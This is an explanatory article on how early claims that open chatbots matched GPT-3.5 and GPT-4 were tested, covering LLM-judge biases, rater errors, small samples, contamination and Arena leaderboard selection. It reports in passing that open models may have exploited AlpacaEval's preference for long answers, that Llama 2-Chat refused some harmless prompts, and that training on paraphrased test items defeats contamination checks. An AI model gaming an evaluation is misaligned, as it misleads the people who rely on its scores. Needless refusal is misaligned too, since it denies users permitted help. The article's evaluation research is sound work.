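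LMSYS also broke the comparison down by subject. The figures below, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, are each model's average win rate against the five other models in the test.

| Category | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 63.8% | 45.8 |
| Roleplay | 39.2% | 60.6% | 21.4 |
| Extracting information from a text | 29.2% | 48.8% | 19.6 |
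| Coding | 36.9% | 55.0% | 18.1 |
| Reasoning | 20.1% | 32.6% | 12.5 |
| Writing | 39.7% | 50.9% | 11.2 |
| Humanities and social science | 47.5% | 53.8% | 6.3 |
| Science and engineering | 47.0% | 52.8% | 5.8 |

Mathematics stands out as a weak point. LMSYS also singled out extraction and coding, although Vicuna trailed by slightly more in roleplay. With only ten questions per category, differences of a few points mean little.

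The two smallest gaps are in the categories that are supposed to test knowledge, yet GPT-3.5 led Vicuna-13B by 18 points on the multiple-choice MMLU. When answering an open question, such as how inflation relates to unemployment, a model can leave out material it would get wrong, which it can't do on a multiple-choice exam. The judge may also have missed errors in confident explanations, as in the Berkeley team's example about reinforcement learning.

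MT-Bench scores still depend heavily on presentation. LMSYS trained one version of Vicuna-7B on only about 3,000 conversations, selected for variety from exchanges with GPT-4. This version scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.00 for the version trained on the full dataset and 2.74 for the base model. On MMLU, the full dataset helped far more than the small one. A model's MT-Bench score is therefore a poor measure of how much it knows.

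### Benchmarks with right answers

Two groups outside LMSYS measured knowledge and skill more directly in June. Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) argued in *INSTRUCTEVAL* that claims such as "90% ChatGPT Quality" could mislead the public into thinking that highly capable assistants were easy to reproduce. They tested Vicuna-13B and other open models on five benchmarks covering exam knowledge, complex instructions, arithmetic based on a passage, reasoning about hypothetical events, and programming.

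Vicuna averaged 39.2% across the five benchmarks, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT. It solved 15.2% of the programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 48.1%. Vicuna's average was only 1.0 point higher than that of the LLaMA model it was built on. Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on academic tasks, averaged 47.4%, beating Vicuna at a quarter of its size. But Flan-T5 failed every programming problem, and the other four benchmarks resemble the tasks it was trained on. This average would therefore be a poor guide to which chatbot people should use.

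*How Far Can Camels Go?*, a broader study from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, compared 12 training datasets. Wang and colleagues combined seven of them, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models, and used the mixture to fine-tune LLaMA at four sizes up to 65 billion parameters. They named the resulting models Tülu. Their tests were five benchmarks with reference answers and AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of text-davinci-003.

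| Test | LLaMA 65B, without fine-tuning | Tülu 65B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 58.7 | 59.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0 | 59.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 58.1 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 88.0 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 56.8 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 70.8 |
| HumanEval (programming, up to ten attempts) | 46.9 | 49.4 | 88.4 | 94.1 |
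| AlpacaEval (preferred to text-davinci-003) | – | 61.8 | 83.6 | 93.5 |
| **Average** | – | **56.7** | **72.3** | **86.9** |

Tülu 65B was one of the strongest open models of its time, but it was still 15.6 points behind ChatGPT on average. The gap was by far the largest in programming, where Tülu solved 49.4% of problems and ChatGPT 88.4% when given ten attempts at each, and 29.2% and 72.2% when given one. Programming scores vary with the set-up, and Chia and colleagues reported a lower score for ChatGPT, 48.1%, but even that is well above Tülu's 29.2%.

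Wang and colleagues wrote that Tülu 65B lagged behind ChatGPT in every evaluation setting. Their table has an exception, TyDiQA, where Tülu scored 56.6 to ChatGPT's 51.9 when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The score depends on how closely the model's words match a reference. Tülu's advantage did not come from its fine-tuning data, since LLaMA scored 56.8 without fine-tuning. ChatGPT may have lost points for a chatty style, because a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned only on ShareGPT conversations dropped to 31.6. Without the passage, ChatGPT led Tülu by 20.0 to 13.3.

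Prompting also mattered on Big-Bench Hard, the test behind Orca's parity claim. The scores in the table are for models that reasoned step by step. When the models answered directly, Tülu 65B scored 48.4, ChatGPT scored 49.0, and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained only on the human-written datasets scored 53.1. This supports the suspicion that Orca's 49.7 matched ChatGPT because the testing method lowered ChatGPT's score.

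The more flattering figure in the Tülu paper's abstract, 87% of ChatGPT's performance on average, takes the best open model separately for each test. No single model was best on every test, and Tülu 65B's average was 78% of ChatGPT's. The lower figure is more useful for anyone choosing one model.

The table is also relevant to the Berkeley team's argument that fine-tuning adds little knowledge or skill. At 65 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the seven datasets raised the MMLU score by half a point and lowered the Big-Bench Hard score. With five solved examples in the MMLU prompt, Tülu 65B scored 60.8, below its base model's 63.3. The smallest LLaMA gained 13.3 points on MMLU from the same data. Fine-tuning seems to have helped small models a lot and large ones much less, except in mathematics, where the 65B model gained nine points.

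### Preference and long answers

Like the Berkeley team, Wang and colleagues found that preference tests and benchmarks disagreed. Their 13-billion-parameter models' win rates on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens (different words and word pieces) in each model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. They also built a mock judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

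Wang and colleagues did not believe that GPT-4 was judging answers by length alone, and the correlation cannot prove that it was, since the datasets with long answers may also have had better ones. Still, the disagreement with the benchmarks was large. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while the one trained on FLAN v2, which has very short answers, won 3.2%. On MMLU, the FLAN model was slightly ahead, at 50.6 to 49.3. The ShareGPT model also scored higher than Tülu 65B on AlpacaEval, 70.5 to 61.8, although Tülu was clearly better on all five other tests.

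The team also recruited 18 raters, researchers at the Allen Institute or students at the University of Washington, to judge answers to 332 requests. Of these, 252 came from the *Self-Instruct* test set, which the Alpaca team had used, and 80 came from the Vicuna benchmark. The raters could look things up online. They first decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it met the request without significant errors or repetition, and then decided which of two answers was more helpful.

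These raters still found what the team called a "nontrivial gap" between Tülu 65B and ChatGPT, although both sets of questions had produced results close to parity a few months earlier. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but careful judges could evidently see differences on questions that LMSYS had come to consider too easy.

Models also ranked differently depending on whether the judge was asked if an answer was acceptable or which of two answers was better. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the smallest Tülu (7 billion parameters) had a higher win rate than the 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, 48.6% to 43.4%. But the raters accepted the larger model's answers more often. A plain, correct answer can lose to a fuller one that contains a mistake, though a user who needs the answer to be right would usually want the plain one.

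### How close the models were in conversation

Arena users may still have had good reason to like Vicuna. Chia and colleagues also tested writing, using 200 prompts for memos, poems, arguments and the like, and described the open models' abilities as impressive. ChatGPT graded those answers for relevance and coherence but not for accuracy, which matters less in a poem than in an answer to a tax question.

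Proprietary assistants could also be popular without scoring well on exams. Claude Instant, Anthropic's cheaper model, scored 61.3 on MMLU, nearly nine points below GPT-3.5-turbo and slightly below Guanaco-65B. Arena users nevertheless rated it 26 points above GPT-3.5-turbo in June. They apparently valued qualities that MMLU doesn't measure, such as tone, clarity or willingness to help, which also matter in an assistant.

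Vicuna-13B closed 71% of the gap between LLaMA-13B and GPT-3.5-turbo on MT-Bench and 77% on the Arena's rating scale, but only 22% on MMLU and 4% on the average of Chia and colleagues' five benchmarks. The scales are too different for exact comparison, but the difference is very large. Vicuna was fairly close to GPT-3.5 in casual conversation but not in knowledge, mathematics or programming.

A larger base model narrowed the conversational gap further. LMSYS released Vicuna-33B in June, and by December it had 11,671 Arena votes and a rating of 1093. The March version of GPT-3.5-turbo was rated 1106 and the June version 1112, so Arena voters should favor Vicuna-33B in about 48% of matches against the first and 47% against the second. But on MMLU, Vicuna-33B scored 59.2, almost 11 points below GPT-3.5-turbo.

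## Why the early tests overstated open models

Vicuna's 92% and Guanaco's 99.3% both came from GPT-4's grades on the same 80 questions, and users later ranked both model families below GPT-3.5-turbo. From May 2023, several groups looked for the reason by changing only one part of a test. They swapped the two answers, padded one, planted errors in one or reworded a question. Some of the faults they found were large but can't explain the two figures, and one probably worked against Vicuna.

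### The order of the answers

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on the 80 questions twice, once with each chatbot's answer first. They did the same with Alpaca as Vicuna's opponent and with ChatGPT as the judge. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the verdict.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when listed first | Vicuna's wins when listed second | Verdicts that changed |
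|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4's verdict on nearly half of the questions when Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca. GPT-4 could distinguish a good chatbot from a poor one, but order had the most influence when two answers were close in quality, as they would be if an open model matched a proprietary one.

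GPT-4's consistency as a judge also depended on the type of question. In LMSYS's own tests, reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first on 86% of mathematics and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing and 36% of humanities questions. Most Vicuna benchmark questions were open-ended.

However, the order of the answers probably did not inflate Vicuna's original 92%. That figure is much closer to the 91% that Dettmers and colleagues found with ChatGPT listed first than to the 99% they found with Vicuna first. In the table above, Vicuna also won a larger share of questions outright when listed first than the 45% it won or tied in LMSYS's test. Both comparisons suggest that LMSYS listed ChatGPT first, which would have lowered Vicuna's score by several points. GPT-4 may have changed between the tests,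 so this is an inference. Order also cannot explain Guanaco's 99.3%, because that figure averages both orders.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 a more reliable judge. Three of them compared all 80 pairs of answers and treated the majority verdict as correct. GPT-4 with the original prompt agreed with that verdict on 52.7% of questions. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before giving grades raised agreement to 56.5%, and averaging three such attempts with the answers in each order raised it to 62.5%. The individual researchers agreed with the majority on 71.7% of questions on average, even though their own votes counted toward it.

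The team got 73.8% by giving the 20% of questions with the least consistent verdicts to the human judges. Some of this gain was automatic, since the same three people's verdicts were the standard. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't improve GPT-4's ability to tell which answer is better.

LMSYS adopted a stricter rule that counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and treats any inconsistent result as a tie. This is sensible for a rating that splits ties evenly, but it would badly inflate a win-or-tie rate. In the comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT, all 37 changed verdicts would become ties and count toward Vicuna's win-or-tie rate.

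### Length and style

LMSYS tested whether language models used as judges favor padded answers. It took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each item without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude each chose the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 chose it in only two.

Such crude padding is easy to spot, though, and GPT-4 was much more sensitive to ordinary differences in length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a version of AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the opponent. They asked several models to answer its 805 requests concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when one sentence in the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when that sentence asked for detail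 instead.

Some of that difference may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be more useful. To estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length, Dubois and colleagues fitted this equation to its verdicts:

P(model preferred) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The three terms inside the brackets are:

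- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the difference in quality between the model and its opponent, known as the baseline.
- **Length:** ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is how much that difference typically varies. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The fitted number φ measures how much length sways the judge.
- **Request:** γₓ is the difficulty of request x, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

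After fitting the equation, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the probabilities over all the requests. Suppose a model has a quality difference of −0.5, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one σ longer than the baseline's. If we leave out the request term, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the judge prefers the model about 53% of the time. Without the length term, the win rate is 38%.

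The correction greatly reduced the effect of the prompt:

| Model | Original win rate: concise, normal, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, an open model | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4, 9.2, 12.8 | 15.8, 19.3, 22.0 |

The correction for answer length also narrowed the lead of some open models. With normal prompts, Mixtral's win rate was twice GPT-3.5-turbo's before the correction and about 1.2 times as high after it. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's preference for long answers. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

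Developers can still influence the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the response length requested.

LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Its style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS estimates how much each difference sways voters and rates the models as if their answers had the same style. Length had by far the largest effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Like the AlpacaEval correction, style control relies on correlations, so it may discount some real quality if better models tend to format their answers well.

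The evidence that longer answers helped Vicuna and Guanaco is circumstantial. LMSYS asked GPT-4 to consider the level of detail when judging answers, and the Tülu researchers found that AlpacaEval win rates correlated closely with the number of different words in the answers. But ChatGPT was also wordy, as OpenAI had admitted, so it is unclear whether the open models or ChatGPT benefited more from length.

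### Self-preference and missed errors

An LLM judge may also favour its own writing. LMSYS found that GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often with GPT-4 as the judge than with human judges. The difference was 25% for Claude judging itself, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The team did not consider this proof of bias, because the data were limited and an answer is hard to rewrite in another model's style without changing its quality.

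Self-preference is a poor explanation for parity with ChatGPT, because GPT-4, the judge, wrote neither side's answers. Training on ChatGPT's conversations may have made Vicuna sound like an OpenAI model, but that would not have given it an advantage over ChatGPT, which sounded like one too. In comparisons with GPT-4, the bias would make open models look worse. LIMA's results fit this pattern, since it beat or tied GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons judged by humans and 34% of those judged by GPT-4.

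GPT-4's errors in marking mathematics could have helped Vicuna a little. LMSYS had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, GPT-4 could work out on its own that a purchase of books cost $280, but after seeing answers of $115 and $295, it made an arithmetic mistake and endorsed $295.

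Asking GPT-4 to solve each problem before judging cut its judging failures from 14 to 6, and adding its own independent solution to the prompt cut them to 3. These errors favour whichever chatbot makes more mistakes. But coding and mathematics made up only one of the Vicuna benchmark's eight categories, so the errors must have had little effect on the total score.

### The defence of GPT-4 as a judge

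LMSYS defended the method mainly on the grounds that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The team recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. On first turns, GPT-4 and a human judge agreed on 85% of the comparisons in which neither called a tie, while two human judges agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

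This is good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for a human judge when one model is clearly better. It is weaker evidence for parity claims, because the average includes easy pairs such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA-13B. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about 70% of the time for the most evenly matched models and nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal ones. The 70% figure is the relevant one for parity claims, and chance agreement would be 50%.

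The team also showed human judges GPT-4's reasoning when they disagreed with it. The judges found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by a confident explanation. Either way, a model judge that agrees with people is only as reliable as those people.

### Errors that human raters miss

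Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested human raters on 40 of the Vicuna benchmark's own questions. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer, some correct and others with deliberate mistakes, and checked and edited the results by hand. In one answer with major errors, the advice for dealing with stress includes drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The judges included 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 people with at least a master's degree, and GPT-4. The results are chess-style ratings:

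| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

By the rating formula, crowd workers would prefer a correct answer to an equally long one with three major errors only about 59% of the time, and would prefer the long answer with major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. GPT-4 penalized major errors much more heavily but preferred a long answer with minor errors to a short correct one. The experts did better than the crowd, but their ratings are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

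This experiment bears directly on Guanaco because Wu and Aji hired workers from the same marketplace as Dettmers and colleagues, had them judge answers to the same benchmark, and largely copied the earlier study's instructions. The workers who rated Guanaco above ChatGPT may well have missed many of Guanaco's errors.

As a remedy, Wu and Aji proposed rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved GPT-4's judgments considerably, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

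Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated the effect of a confident tone. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowd workers to mark errors in the answers. The instructions told workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also marked a sample of about 60 answers for each kind of instruction. These are the shares of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals:

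| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the answers became more confident, crowd workers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The workers' error rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. The samples are too small to establish that a confident tone made the models less accurate, and the researchers knew what they were testing, which could have biased their ratings. But the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

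When Hosking and colleagues asked for overall quality scores instead, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors mattered much less. This supports the Berkeley team's suspicion that raters missed errors because the team's imitation models had copied ChatGPT's authoritative style almost perfectly.

### Easy questions and small samples

Even a perfect judge would have left a wide margin of error with only 80 questions. For a win rate p measured on n questions, the 95% margin is

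1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 80, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/80), or 0.11. A measured win rate of 50% is therefore consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 39% to 61%. The same calculation for other tests gives:

| Test | Number of comparisons | Margin of error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna benchmark | 80 | ±11.0 |
| Alpaca against text-davinci-003, without ties | 179 | ±7.3 |
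| LIMA's human study, per opponent | 300 | ±5.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | ±3.5 |
| OpenAssistant prompts used for Guanaco | 953 | ±3.2 |

A margin of error of three points requires about 1,070 questions. Hiring more raters for the same 80 questions would reduce the noise from individual opinions, but it would not show how the models do on other questions.

Sampling error alone is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but it tends to exaggerate results when a team tests several models or uses several measures and puts the best result in the abstract. Dettmers and colleagues tested more than a dozen fine-tuned models and reported the highest score, although it came from one of their largest models, which they had good reason to expect to do best.

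The choice of questions had a more consistent effect. By GPT-4's ratings, Guanaco 65B's expected win rate against ChatGPT was nine percentage points lower on the OpenAssistant prompts than on the Vicuna questions, and the Vicuna model's was 12 points lower. Part of the drop could be due to chance and, for the Vicuna model, to the other languages in the larger OpenAssistant set. But LMSYS had also come to consider the 80 Vicuna questions too easy.

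### Test questions in the training data

Benchmarks with right answers avoid many of these problems, but a model may have seen the questions in training. Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of text that match the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how easily rewording defeats this check. They had a language model paraphrase test questions until the search no longer found them. For instance, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

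They then trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the paraphrases. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about the same as GPT-4's, and its GSM8K score rose from 28.7 to 95.3. A version of Llama built for programming rose from 36.0 to 81.1 on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0. A small open model could appear to match GPT-4 without gaining any of GPT-4's general ability.

This was deliberate cheating, repeated over many passes through the data, so it shows how much contamination could do and not how much it usually does. To look for accidental cases, the team built a detector that finds the training examples most similar to each test question and asks GPT-4 whether any of them is a rewording. It found these overlaps in datasets that developers had actually used:

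- CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by text-davinci-003, contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%).
- WizardLM's training data contained rewordings of 75 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (0.5%).
- MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, overlapped with 769 of the 5,000 problems in a benchmark called MATH (15.4%).

If WizardLM had got all 75 of those MMLU questions wrong before training and right afterwards, its score would have risen by only half a point. The HumanEval overlap is more serious. Tülu's training mixture included CodeAlpaca, which may have raised its programming score. Tülu 65B was still far behind ChatGPT in programming, and any such contamination would mean the real gap was larger than the scores showed.

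Zhang and colleagues commissioned new school mathematics problems, known as GSM1k, to test for contamination without access to the training data. They took care to match the difficulty of GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Another group, working under time pressure, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

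Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, as did Mistral's proprietary model, Mistral Large. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests they had partly memorised it.

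Contamination therefore raised the scores of some open models more than those of the leading proprietary ones, but only by a few points, too little to explain their overall performance. Phi-2 lost six points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size. A small drop also doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models had learned to solve such problems in general, whether or not they had seen the test.

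### Leaderboards and judges since 2025

Blind voting on the Arena removed several of the early faults, but developers could still choose which model to enter. In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place. The rating belonged to an unreleased experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They then added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

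Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the Arena's rules encouraged this kind of selection. A few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result, and the paper named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private variants on the Arena itself and reported that testing even a few could bring large gains.

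The Arena's operators replied that any developer could ask for private tests and that new votes after a model's release would correct a lucky score. They also argued that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck.

Arithmetic supports that last objection. The best of ten random scores averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best would add 100 points only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. If ten identical models each received 3,000 votes, chance would give their ratings a standard deviation of only about six points, and the best would gain about ten. Most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from versions that voters actually preferred.

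The operators' reply does not resolve the problem, because a company that can test many versions can choose the one that best suits Arena voters, who reward style as well as accuracy. Maverick's experimental version may have deserved its votes, but its rating did not measure the version Meta released for download.

LLM judges have become much better at recognising correct answers, but they agree with human preferences about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, using about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each comparison is objectively correct, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 matched the label 66.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 95.6% of the time. On the MT-Bench comparisons, which people had judged by preference, the two models matched the human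 choice 83.2% and 84.8% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement with people probably comes from differences in taste that no judge could resolve.

Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. They calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. Ties probably account for part of the difference between the two figures, since the 85% excludes them and the kappa seems to include them. With only two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

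The order of the answers still affects some judges. Without bias, each position should win half the time. Norman and colleagues found a deviation of 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen was also highly consistent when it repeated the same comparison, so a consistent verdict can still be biased. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

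The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of the 21 judges. This is surprising because fuller answers are often better. However, they used only one set of judging instructions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges of images and text on answers with the same meaning but different lengths. Extra length affected those judges even more than a change of order did, and they tended to favour their own answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction designed for one company's judge may not work for another's.

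### Which faults explain the 92% and the 99.3%

The score ratio and the easy questions best explain both figures. Vicuna's result was roughly in line with the later Arena votes, but the ratio turned it into 92%. Guanaco 65B had a modest lead over ChatGPT in GPT-4's direct comparisons, but that lead disappeared on the larger set of questions. Sampling error could account for a few more points, since Guanaco's margin of error was 4.4 points.

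The human ratings that put Guanaco above ChatGPT need a separate explanation. The most likely one is that raters didn't check facts, given how poorly similar workers did on half of the same questions.

Long answers and a confident tone may have helped both models, but the studies that measured those effects used other models' answers. Contamination probably didn't matter much, because most of the Vicuna questions had no correct answer to memorise, and Dettmers and colleagues found no overlap between the questions and their training data.

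## Later claims against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and which of them stood (July 2023 to 2024)

From July 2023, the parity claims came from developers who had trained new base models or built on ones much better than the original LLaMA. Their tests varied as widely as before, from a single benchmark of 80 or 164 questions to Meta's human comparisons of answers to more than 4,000 prompts. By the end of 2023, Arena users rated the best open chatbots about level with GPT-3.5, and by mid-2024 they rated some level with the first version of GPT-4.

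### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, a set of assistants made from it. The largest base model had 70 billion parameters and took 1.72 million GPU-hours to train, about 21 times as many as the model behind Alpaca. Alpaca's team paid at most $4 per GPU-hour, and at that rate the training would cost nearly $7 million. Meta then used instruction tuning and several rounds of RLHF to make the assistants. Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco were all trained without RLHF.

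*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared the 70B assistant, Llama 2-Chat, with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo on 4,173 prompts, more than half of them multi-turn conversations. Three people judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, which let them record mild preferences, as LIMA's raters could not. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. If each tie counts as half a win, it scored about 52%. Its lead of 3.5 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 2.5.

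Meta called Llama 2-Chat "competitive with ChatGPT" rather than advertising its win-or-tie rate of 67.5%. In the study, Meta gave both models the same system message, which told them to be helpful, safe and honest. When it repeated the study without giving ChatGPT that message, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from the 36% reported in the main text to 44%.

The prompts covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and conversation. None involved coding or reasoning, according to the team. Coding was the model's weakest area. On HumanEval, the Llama 2 base model solved 29.9% of problems, against the 48.1% that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5. It came much closer to GPT-3.5 on MMLU exam questions (68.9% against 70.0%) and school mathematics (56.8% against 57.1%).

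Chiang and colleagues published new Arena ratings in December, which put Llama 2-Chat 70B 37 points below the March version of GPT-3.5. At that gap, it should win about 45% of matches, seven percentage points less than in Meta's study. Arena users also ask for code, and they tend to vote against refusals. Touvron and colleagues had noticed that safety training made their model overly cautious with some harmless prompts. Meta's claim was nearly right for everyday requests in its five categories, but somewhat too favorable for the wider range on the Arena.

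### WizardCoder, Phind and GPT-4's score of 67

On 24 August 2023 Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming. Within days, two teams fine-tuned its 34-billion-parameter model and announced that their versions had outscored GPT-4 on HumanEval.

Phind, a start-up that makes a programming assistant, trained two models for three hours on 32 GPUs, using about 80,000 of its own problems and solutions. The models solved 67.6% and 69.5% of HumanEval, and Phind gave GPT-4's score as 67%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the first model beat GPT-4 by one problem and the second by four. Two days after Code Llama's release, the WizardLM team reported 73.2% for WizardCoder-34B, which it had made by applying its Evol-Instruct method to programming exercises.

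Both teams were using the score that OpenAI had published in March. The WizardLM team acknowledged this by labelling the model it compared against "GPT4 (2023/03/15)". It also tested the then-current models itself in late August. It reported 82.0% for GPT-4 and 72.5% for GPT-3.5 in a note on the original release page, which TheBloke reproduced in *WizardCoder Python 34B V1.0*. By the team's own measurement, WizardCoder was about level with GPT-3.5 and nearly nine points behind GPT-4. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) later concluded in *WizardCoder* that the model "still falls significantly behind" GPT-4.

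The press used the more exciting comparison. The Decoder's headline, *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*, did not specify the version of GPT-4, although an update to the article mentioned the score of 82.

The difference between GPT-4's scores of 67 in March and 82 in August may come from how it was tested rather than from an improvement in the model. A later table on WizardLM's *WizardCoder* page lists a score of 88.4 for GPT-4 in May 2023, and OpenAI did not switch its API to the June version of GPT-4 until 27 June, so the May test presumably used the March model. If so, the same version can score 67 or 88 depending on how the tester prompts it and runs the test, and the original claim compared scores from two different set-ups.

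HumanEval was also a lenient test. It checks each program on fewer than ten inputs on average, so a faulty program can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many checks for the same 164 problems. The paper also identified faults in 18 of the original reference solutions. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets.

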